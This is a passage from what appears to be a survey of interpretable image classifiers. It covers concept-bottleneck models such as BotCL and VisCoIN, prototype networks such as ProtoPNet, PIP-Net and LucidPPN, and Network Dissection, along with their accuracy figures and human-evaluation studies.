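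The number of units affected what they learned. With 5 units on CIFAR-10, some classes had no unit. With 15, horses, trucks and cars had two each, and only this model had a unit for deer. Accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.7% whatever the number of units, as expected when the answer does not depend on the concepts.

The reconstruction loss seems to matter more. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model without the decoder, its accuracy rose slightly, but they could no longer see what a unit's top images had in common. Some units trained with the decoder resembled human concepts the model had not been given. One unit's top images of animals looked like those of a unit trained on the label "long neck", and one unit for birds resembled "red wing".

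In a small naming study described in the paper's supplementary material, ten people looked at five top images for each of five CIFAR-10 units and chose the closest description from a list containing the class names and words such as "pointy", "round" and "white". They agreed on 90% to 100% of the images. For ten ImageNet units, the options included "wolf", "cat face" and "stripes", and agreement ranged from 50% to 100%. This agreement is better evidence of what the pictures show than of what the unit detects, since five pictures of dogs may also all show a lawn, and the unit could be responding to either.

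### BotCL: concepts with a place in the image

The Bottleneck Concept Learner, or BotCL, classifies an image using only the concepts it has learned, and it maps where each concept appears. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) bases BotCL on *slot attention*, a mechanism in which each of a fixed set of learned vectors picks out the image regions that match it.

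A standard network first produces a list of features for each region of the image. BotCL learns one vector per concept, called a prototype, and compares it with the features of every region. It gives each region a number between 0 and 1, which is high where the concept seems to be present. These numbers form an attention map over the image. To get a single value for the whole image, BotCL adds them up and applies the function tanh, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. In a toy image with four regions and attention values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the sum is 1.8 and the concept's value is 0.95, or "present". If the values add up to only 0.1, the concept's value is 0.10, or "absent".

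As in the blue jay example, the classifier computes one weighted sum of these values for each class, with no other terms. A positive weight means the concept tends to occur with the class, and a negative weight means it rarely does.

Besides the usual classification loss, training uses four others:

- The *self-supervision* loss takes one of two forms. For digits, a decoder has to redraw the image from the concept values, as in the Sarkar framework. For photographs, where objects can be anywhere, Wang and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which rewards similar concept values for two images of the same class and different ones for two images of different classes.
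- The *consistency* loss compares the regions that a concept picks out in different images and penalises differences between their features.
- The *distinctiveness* loss penalises two concepts that pick out regions with similar features.
- The *quantisation* loss pushes every concept value towards 0 or 1.

BotCL's accuracy on the bird images was 74.0%, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network of the same kind. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, it was 79.5%, compared with 78.6%. With more than 200 classes, BotCL was less accurate than the ordinary network, and training failed with 300 or more concepts.

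The contrastive loss raised accuracy on the birds considerably. But like the majority vote on bird labels, it favours the same concept values for every photograph of a species, regardless of what the photograph shows.

The concept values are also not strictly yes or no. When Wang and colleagues increased the weight of the quantisation loss, accuracy fell. They explain that the values had encoded extra information, such as how large an area a concept occupies. This is leakage, as described in the previous section. The tanh step makes this possible. If a photograph has 49 regions and each gets an attention value of 0.02, the sum is 0.98 and tanh turns it into a concept value of 0.75, although no region shows the concept clearly.

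A newer unsupervised model treats each concept as a random yes-or-no variable from the start. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* that the model nearly matches ordinary networks in accuracy and that people found its concepts more intuitive than those of earlier models. But it also represents concepts with vectors, which gave supervised models more room for leakage.

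### How a seven became a nine

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues could use the decoder to see what a concept did. They set one concept's value to zero and compared the redrawn digit with the original.

One concept was active for sevens, but its attention map marked no obvious part of the digit. When the researchers switched it off, a circle appeared at the top of the redrawn seven, which then looked like a nine. They concluded that the concept stood for the absence of the stroke that would close the circle. The supplementary materials of *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* show the same change in several differently written sevens. Another concept marked the lower end of the vertical stroke in a nine, and switching that concept off made the redrawn digit look like a zero.

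This is better evidence for a name than top-activating images alone, because it shows how the concept value affects the decoder's output. The decoder is separate from the classifier, but the classifier's weights give some evidence of how it uses the concept, since they make "missing stroke" one of the two concepts that contributed most to the answer "seven".

BotCL has no decoder for photographs, so Wang and colleagues instead searched the dataset for the images whose concept values most resembled those of a yellow-headed blackbird. When they switched off the concept for the yellow head, more black-headed birds appeared among the eight best matches. Switching off a concept for feet changed nothing, presumably because nearly all the birds have visible feet.

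### Testing the units against known shapes

Nobody knows which concepts a model should find in photographs, so Wang and colleagues also used computer-generated images. These contained up to fifteen kinds of shape, only five of which determined the classes. A good unit would cover one of those five whenever it appeared and ignore the other four.

They measure the second property with a score called purity. If a unit covers its own shape in 90% of cases and one other shape in 30%, its purity is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. BotCL's average purity was 0.74, and its classification accuracy was 99.8%. A simpler method, which groups similar image regions into clusters, reached a purity of 0.98 but an accuracy of 74.7%. BotCL's units therefore classified the images very well, but naming each unit after a single shape would often have been wrong.

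### What people called the units

Wang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the concepts BotCL learned. Twenty people examined each digit concept and thirty examined each bird concept. They saw the ten images that activated the concept most strongly, with the attended regions highlighted. Free descriptions would have been hard to compare, so the workers chose phrases from a fixed vocabulary, or "None of them" if they found nothing consistent.

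For comparison, the researchers made concepts by picking phrases from the vocabulary and marking matching regions by hand. They also made meaningless concepts by highlighting random regions in random images. In the table, the second score rises when participants choose the same phrases, and the third rises when they give similar answers for different concepts.

| Images | Concepts | Answers other than "None of them" | Agreement between participants | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
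|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hand-made | 100% | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Digits | BotCL | 82.5% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Digits | Random | 12.2% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Birds | Hand-made | 94.9% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87.4% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Birds | Random | 21.2% | 0.20 | 0.57 |

People saw something consistent in most of the units, and on the birds they agreed almost as often as they did about the hand-made concepts. But the overlap score for birds is closer to the score for random regions than to the score for hand-made concepts. Many answers were "wing", "leg", "black" or "perching", so people gave much the same description to units that differ inside the network.

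The digit study covered only 8 of the 20 concepts, because the other 12 were never active. One of the eight had highlighted regions too faint for most participants to identify. The vocabulary offered eight shapes, including "a circle" and "a horizontal line", but no phrase for a missing stroke, so participants could not give the "seven" concept the name that Wang and colleagues had given it after switching it off.

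### What the losses leave open

The training losses in these systems reward concepts that are sufficient for the task, consistent across images and distinct from one another. None of these losses measures whether a person can recognise the concepts.

The three basic losses of the Sarkar framework are not sufficient to determine what each unit represents. For example, one network might have a "crest" unit and a "barred wing" unit, with values of 0.9 and 0.8 for a blue jay and weights of 2 and 1 for that class. A second network might have one unit that outputs the sum of those two values, 1.7, and another that outputs their difference, 0.1. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, its score is 1.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.6, the same as 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 in the first network. The scores also match for every other image, and a decoder can reconstruct the images just as easily from the mixed values, so all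 three losses are equal for both networks.

The units of the second network are much harder to name. The difference unit is most active for birds that have a crest and no wing bars. Someone looking at its top images would probably call it "crest" and miss that wing bars lower its value.

BotCL's additional losses make this kind of mixture less likely, since a sum of two concepts would not stay near 0 or 1. But these losses measure consistency and distinctness by comparing the network's own features. Two regions can have similar features but look unrelated to a person, or have different features but both look like "black wing". The losses are also only penalties, which training balances against accuracy, so even the properties they reward are not guaranteed, as in the case of BotCL's modest purity on the shapes.

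### Using generative models to show a concept

If a concept's top images do not show which of their features matters, one could change the concept's value and draw the resulting image, as Wang and colleagues did with digits. Photographs require a much better decoder. One candidate is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other.

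Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the decoder in the Sarkar framework with a generative adversarial network. Their best models gained 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. They still named each concept by looking at its top five images. One concept was for antlers, and another, for the colour white, was active for both ships and cars. When there are many classes, the explanation can differ substantially from the model's prediction. On CIFAR-100 the best base classifier was right 65.5% of the time, but predictions from its concepts alone were right only 45.1% of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the images.

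Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, used the generator for the explanation itself. Their system, VisCoIN, starts with a trained classifier and image generator and leaves both unchanged. It learns a set of concepts, a weighted sum that predicts the class from them, and a "translator" that turns the concept values into instructions for the generator. The concepts therefore determine the prediction. On the birds, its accuracy was 79.4%, against 80.6% for the original classifier.

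To inspect a concept, a user has the generator redraw a photograph, then multiplies that concept's value by, say, four and has the image redrawn with the other values unchanged. Increasing one concept important to the bronzed cowbird enlarged the bird's red eye, so the researchers named it "red eye". That name would have been hard to infer from a row of photographs of whole cowbirds. The method can also reveal that a name is too narrow. In a model that judged whether faces were young or old, changing one concept altered both a squint and a beard.

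Parekh and colleagues also retested the Sarkar framework. They generated images with a concept set high and images with it set to zero, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. For the birds, the classifier was right 85% of the time with VisCoIN's concepts and 56% with the Sarkar framework's, where guessing gives 50%. In another test, they removed the most relevant concepts, redrew the image and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The typical drop was 0.25 for VisCoIN and below 0.001 for the Sarkar framework. These comparisons are somewhat unfair because both tests use redrawn images and the Sarkar framework has only a simple decoder. It may score poorly because the decoder redraws images badly, even if the concepts are useful.

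The explanations are also still long, even with clearer pictures. VisCoIN used 256 concepts for the birds, and on average 27 of them had a relevance above 0.2 for a given species, on a scale where the most relevant concept scores 1. When Parekh and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts for each image, accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 59.3%, so a person who looked at only those 16 would miss much of what the model uses.

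The generator also has limits. In the main version of VisCoIN, 5 of the 14 vectors that control the image come from values outside the concepts, which helps the redrawn image resemble the original. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may encode information that the name people would give it doesn't cover, and that a feature the generator cannot draw is difficult to show. When the generator can draw the feature, someone still has to notice the difference between the two pictures and name it.

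## ProtoPNet: units explained by image patches instead of words

Some networks explain each unit with a small piece of a training photograph instead of a word, so the reason for a decision takes the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of an earlier bird". Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known example, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), in *This Looks Like That*. (Rudin co-authored both this paper and the one on concept whitening, but the two Chens are different people.) They wanted the network to explain its decisions the way people explain a difficult identification. For example, a birdwatcher points to the head and the wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

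### How the network compares parts

A standard convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each roughly representing one patch of the photograph. The next layer contains the prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species in the CUB bird photographs its own ten prototypes, 2,000 in all.

Each prototype is one unit. It measures the squared distance d² between its own vector and the vector at each of the 49 positions, and turns the distance into a similarity:

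s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. Similarity is therefore high for close matches and almost zero for poor ones. The unit's activation is the highest of the 49 similarities, and the class scores are weighted sums of the activations, as in the blue jay example.

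Training has three stages:

1. **Arranging the vectors.** The algorithm adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together to minimise the classification error plus λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep. The clustering cost, Clst, is the squared distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own species, taken for the closest pair and averaged over all images. The separation cost, Sep, is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other species, with a minus sign. If a cardinal's closest patch is 0.2 from a cardinal prototype and 1.5 from any other species' prototype, the image contributes 0.2 to Clst and −1.5 to Sep. The final weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species.
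2. **Projection.** The algorithm replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from any training image of the same species.
3. **Setting the final weights.** Everything else stays fixed while the algorithm adjusts the last layer. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model seldom relies on reasons such as "it is a cardinal because it does not resemble a jay".

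Projection makes a patch available as an explanation. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot change a correct prediction if the prediction is confident enough and the prototypes move only a little. To display a prototype, they run its source photograph through the network, enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

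This ties the patch to its prototype more closely than a top-activating image is tied to a unit, since that image is only an example of what the unit responds to. After projection, the prototype's vector is exactly the vector the network computes for one position in one known photograph, and the decision depends on distances to that vector.

### One woodpecker, and the accuracy on birds and cars

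Chen and colleagues show how the model classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One of the prototypes for that species comes from a head and best matches the bird's head in the new photograph, with a similarity of 6.499. Another comes from a wing and matches the wing, with a similarity of 4.392. At the starting weight of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The species' other prototypes add their own points. The network scores every other species the same way and picks the one with the highest total, which in this case is the correct species.

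An image can also partly match prototypes from related species. The head of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype from its own species and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

On bird photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the underlying network. Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of two older networks by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points and lowered that of four others by between 0.3 and 3.5. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect for each species. On uncropped photographs, single models reached 73% to 76%.

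The second dataset, Stanford Cars, has 196 car models. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy loss of at most 3 points on it, and an accuracy of 91.4% for three combined networks. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) lists 86.1% for a single ProtoPNet.

Other groups have not always matched these results. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026), a ProtoPNet trained on the birds reached 66.4%, while an ordinary network of the same type reached 79.1%. Training may partly explain the difference. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on such models, describes their training as a sequence of steps with many settings that need careful tuning, and as less stable than that of ordinary networks. Different training runs also find different prototypes.

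### When the network and the viewer disagree about likeness

The explanation "this looks like that" is informative only if the network's measure of similarity matches the viewer's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that two patches should be similar for the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They found patches that the network scored as similar but that look different to people, and also the reverse.

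In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint to see to correctly classified bird photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They chose the noise to make a prototype from a bird's head match the stomach better than the head. On a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, this worked for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate to 34%, but it also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%.

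Someone has to design such noise, so this experiment mostly concerns sabotage. The other experiment used JPEG compression, which can leave traces in images by accident. It makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and people barely notice the traces. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 species, chosen at random from the 200, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. They then tested the model on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

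| Underlying network | Half the species compressed in training: test images compressed the same way | Same model: original test images | Random compression in training: half the species compressed in testing | Same model: original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

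Accuracy falls sharply between the first two columns of results. Photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose photographs were no longer compressed. If these species made up half of the test set, their accuracy dropped by 63 to 72 points. With the compression traces present, accuracy was about 3 to 5 points higher than for the same networks trained on untouched photographs, presumably because compression alone ruled out half of the species.

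The similarities changed too. The prototype that best matched a compressed photograph often had a much lower similarity to the original, although the two pictures would look the same to a person. The similarities did not all shrink by the same factor. Different prototypes ranked highest for the two pictures, so the model's explanations differed.

Nothing in the explanation pointed to compression. A viewer would have seen one bird's head next to another and found the match convincing. The patch was accurate, since it contained the traces the network was using, but a person can't see them. A later section covers hard-to-perceive features like this.

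Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the misleading pattern themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary ProtoPNets depend on compression. They use it to urge caution, especially in medical imaging, where a strange match is harder to recognise than in a picture of a bird.

Their own remedy is to compress each training image with 50% probability, whatever its species. This nearly closes the gap (last two columns of the table), and accuracy on the original photographs is within two points of normal training. The similarities also became less erratic, though the researchers say the problem is "not completely resolved". The remedy is easy to apply, but it works only for disturbances that someone has anticipated.

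Patches are better at revealing misleading patterns that people can see. Elhadri and colleagues show a skin lesion classifier in which one prototype for "benign" was a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who looks at that prototype can tell that something is wrong, probably sooner than they could from a column of weights.

The rectangle can also be in the wrong place. In a deep convolutional network, each of the 49 vectors draws on an area of the photograph much larger than the highlighted patch. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests for this by altering an image only outside the highlighted patch. In one example, the prototype's activation fell by 75%.

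### Which property of the patch matters

In an image patch from a white pelican, the network may be using the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) measured how much hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation each contribute to a match.

The method changes one property of the image at a time. It shifts hue by recolouring, reduces contrast and saturation by blending with grey, distorts shape with a wave, and smooths away texture. If g is the similarity between a prototype and the original image, and ĝ is its similarity to the altered image at the same position, the importance of the property for that image is g − ĝ. For example, if changing a bird's hue lowers the similarity from 4.0 to 3.0, hue has an importance of 1.0.

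To describe the prototype in general, they average the drop in similarity over all training images, weighting each image by its original similarity g. Suppose one photograph shows the feet and has a similarity of 4 and a drop of 1, while another shows no feet and has a similarity of 1 and no drop. The plain average is 0.5, and the weighted average is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The weighted average is fairer because a photograph without feet can't show whether their colour matters.

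The scores are comparable only if the five alterations are about equally strong, so Nauta and colleagues tuned them until each moved the network's internal vectors by the same average distance.

In a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy on the birds, contrast and saturation had modest effects on most prototypes. Hue, shape and texture varied a great deal, hue most of all. Many results were what a person would expect, such as a yellow patch for which hue dominated. Others would have surprised a viewer:

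- One patch showed red webbed feet. Shape hardly mattered and hue did, and the closest matches from other species had red feet that were not webbed.
- Another showed a red eye. Hue had little importance, and the closest matches were birds with light and dark stripes around the eye, some with black eyes.
- A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a bird of another colour because of texture, contrast and shape. The spots mattered and the green did not.

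These cases make it hard to call a patch a safer explanation than a word. "Webbed feet" would have been a false name for the first prototype, but somebody could have discovered the error by testing the unit on other webbed feet. A picture of webbed feet can't be false in that way, but a viewer will probably still think "webbed feet", and nobody will check that name because it is never written down.

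The scores show that hue matters but not which hue. Smoothing the texture can also soften the outline, so the properties are not fully separate. The scores can't be checked against a correct answer, because the method exists to find out what the network uses. Nauta and colleagues say that scores from training and test images do not differ significantly, but the p-values they print for this comparison are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The matching photographs of red feet and striped eyes provide better support, and anyone can inspect them.

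The scores can also distinguish prototypes that look the same. Four patches from white pelicans were hard to tell apart by eye, but one matched images mainly by shape and contrast, another by texture and the other two by hue. Other prototypes were duplicates or close to it. Of 9,000 pairs from the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 nearly identical, and most of the nearly identical pairs also had similar scores. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, also describe the prototypes of earlier models as repetitive and redundant.

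### What people make of the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people use such explanations from four systems on the bird photographs. Besides ProtoPNet, it tested ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and two systems that highlight important regions of the image: Grad-CAM, which is applied after training, and BagNet, which does so by design. Each test had 50 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning. The study hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowing birds.

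In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| System | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Right species picked out of four |
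|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to see what supports an answer one has already been given. Even so, people accepted wrong predictions from ProtoPNet less often than from any other of the four methods. Its explanations also carried information, since participants did twice as well as guessing when they had to choose between species, though they did better still with a simple heatmap.

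The study is weaker evidence that explanations *cause* misplaced trust. No group judged the same predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some people may accept a computer's answer by default, and with 50 participants, a rate of 53.6% is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The result does show that the patches did not enable people to catch the errors.

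Participants also rated how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was practically zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, it was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. Correlations of that size would be significant unless there were few data points, so a modest positive relationship remains possible, but there was no sign that people and the network ranked the matches alike.

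The test was somewhat easier than real use. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and Kim and colleagues removed most of this after trial runs because it was too complicated. On the other hand, expert birdwatchers might have done better than the participants, who had no stake in their choices. Across the four systems, people said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. ProtoPNet reportedly loses much less accuracy than that, but people placed this high value on explanations that had helped them only moderately.

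### More patches, separate colours and fewer prototypes

Later designs are meant to narrow down what a match means. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one, with comparable accuracy. If the patches come from different parts of different birds but are all the same shade of blue, the viewer can conclude that the colour matters. As with top-activating images, this helps only to the extent that the patches differ.

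*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), addresses prototypes that respond to several different things. It learns prototypes partly without class labels, to bring them closer to human vision, and pushes each image patch to belong to a single prototype. It uses few prototypes per decision and can give no answer when nothing matches. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) found that some of PIP-Net's prototypes still combine, for example, throats and heads of different colours, and proposes having users help correct them.

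LucidPPN, a model by Pach and colleagues, separates properties within the network itself, whereas the earlier work by Nauta and colleagues measured them afterwards. The model has two branches. One receives the photograph in grey and can use only shape and texture. The other receives a very coarse colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes. For each species and body part, the network multiplies the two branches' scores at each position. A head with the right shape (0.9) but the wrong colour (0.2) gets 0.18, and the viewer can see that colour was the poor match.

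To test how much the models relied on colour, Pach and colleagues shifted the hues of the bird photographs without changing their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. LucidPPN's grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%, because its input did not change. PIP-Net had therefore relied heavily on colour, but a viewer could not have told how heavily from its patches. On the cars, accuracy was 91.7% with or without the colour branch, which makes sense because cars of one model come in many colours.

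Sixty online workers then tried to tell which of two species a model had chosen from its explanations, without seeing the scores. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the two models is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). LucidPPN cannot separate shape from texture, which Pach and colleagues name as its main limitation. They suggest that written descriptions might help with prototypes whose meaning is unclear.

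Describing prototypes in words would bring back the problem that patches were supposed to avoid. Elhadri and colleagues discuss having a vision-language model describe each prototype, for instance as a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. They point out that this is a post-hoc explanation, based on what the vision-language model detects in the patch, which may not be what the classifier uses. They prefer to change the image in a controlled way, such as by altering a colour, and check whether the prototype still responds.

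Boubekki and Clemmensen question whether prototypes need to be part of training. They train an ordinary network, group its internal vectors for each class into clusters, and use the cluster centres as prototypes. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest centre reached 78.6% on the birds, against 79.1% for the original network. The prototypes determine the predicted class, as in ProtoPNet, but they are found after training. Another version, which is closer to ProtoPNet because it compares separate regions of the image, reached 75.2%.

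*Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulated a more recent prototype model so that it classified birds with 85% accuracy while all its prototypes were patches of cars. So high accuracy is no evidence that the patches mean anything to a viewer.

Work from 2026 mostly improves other parts of the method. *OPAL* (2026) replaces the staged training with a single stage. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends a way of finding which matches between patches and prototypes are enough to settle a decision, so a viewer doesn't have to read every score. Both still show that a patch matches a prototype, but not what makes them match. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, likewise notes that a model can use prototypes in its predictions without making their meaning explicit.

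*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) presents one of the newest models, which classifies mountain gazelles as male or female in photographs from automatic cameras. Each prototype is a set of learned vectors, so it can cover several parts of the animal at once. To find out what a prototype has learned, the researchers run the training photographs through the finished network and look at the ones that activate the prototype most strongly.

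## Network Dissection: naming units from the images that excite them most

Looking through photographs to find out what each unit detects is slow when a network has thousands of units, and two people may describe the same photographs differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this by finding the image regions that excite a unit most, comparing them with regions that people have already labelled, and naming the unit after the concept whose regions overlap best.

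The calculation needs only an activation for each position in an image, so it doesn't depend on how or why the network was built. It can name the filters of an ordinary classifier, and it would work just as well on BotCL's attention maps or ProtoPNet's similarity grids. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes the units of concept bottleneck models among those that need explaining. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) designs a model to be interpretable but names its finer concepts only after training, from a list of 20,000 common English words. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* adapts Network Dissection to networks trained to predict brain activity.

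### From activations to a name

The original probe set, Broden, combines several labelled image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method has five steps:

1. Run every probe image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
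2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
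5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

For example, a probe set might contain 100 bird photographs of 10,000 pixels each, or a million pixels in all. Every unit then has 5,000 marked pixels. The table compares each of two units with two concepts.

| Unit | Concept | Labelled pixels | Marked and labelled | Marked, labelled or both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
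| A | Crest | 4,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 0.20 |
| A | Blue | 60,000 | 4,000 | 61,000 | 0.07 |
| B | Branch | 21,000 | 1,050 | 24,950 | 0.042 |
| B | Crest | 4,000 | 100 | 8,900 | 0.01 |

Network Dissection names unit A "crest", although 80% of the unit's marked pixels are blue and only 30% lie on a crest. "Blue" scores lower because most blue pixels are unmarked. Unit B barely passes the threshold for being named and is called "branch", although 79% of its marked pixels are not on branches and it misses 95% of the branch pixels.

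The fixed number of marked pixels also limits which names are possible. If a concept covers more than 125,000 pixels of the toy probe set, its IoU stays below 5,000 / 125,000 = 0.04 even when every marked pixel lies on it. A concept with fewer than 200 pixels can't pass either. In Broden these limits shift somewhat, because each score uses only images that have some label of the same kind. The 0.04 cut-off is a convention, and Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units get names but not how networks compare with one another.

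In the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues mark the top 1% of activations. They no longer need hand-labelled images because a separate network can outline any of 1,825 concepts in a photograph. This makes it easy to use new images but adds a source of error, since the network's outlines of objects have an average IoU of only 23.4% with human ones.

### Which names appear at which depth

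Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, asked online workers to check the names the method had given to units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network that the researchers had trained to classify scenes. The researchers first selected units for which people could write a description that others accepted. Workers then saw the 15 images that most activated each unit, with the relevant patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the method had supplied it.

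| Layer | Units people could describe | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

The remaining units in each row detect materials. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last. The method's names also improve with depth but remain worse than human descriptions in every layer. The gap is widest for textures in the last layer, where workers approved 96% of the human descriptions and 39% of the method's names. Some disagreements are about what to call the same pattern. For example, a person described one pattern as "horizontal lines", while the method's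 name for it was "crosswalk".

Deeper networks had more nameable units. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found units for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected airplanes, although no training image had an "airplane" label. Its IoU was only 9.0%, but using its activation alone, the researchers could separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different set of photographs, with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still have a useful name, and testing the unit on new images is a better way to check the name than measuring its IoU.

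The training task affects which concepts appear. Zhou and colleagues found almost no units for colours in a network trained to colour in grey photographs. They also retrained an object-recognition network on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their names and 117 changed, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Of those that changed, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 to a similar kind of object. A unit named "dog" may therefore detect a visual pattern that also occurs in other things.

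### What happens when the axes are rotated

Researchers had previously reported that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. If they were right, there would be little reason to name single units. The earlier example of units that mix crests and wing bars shows that they could be right.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation, which turned each unit into a mixture of all 256, and ran Network Dissection again. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

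The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the later layers. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated output and 51.9% with the original.

Training therefore tends to place nameable concepts on single units, but accuracy does not require it, so one cannot infer from a network's accuracy whether its units are nameable. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly but left it with far fewer nameable units. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. Concept whitening deliberately uses this freedom to rotate the axes.

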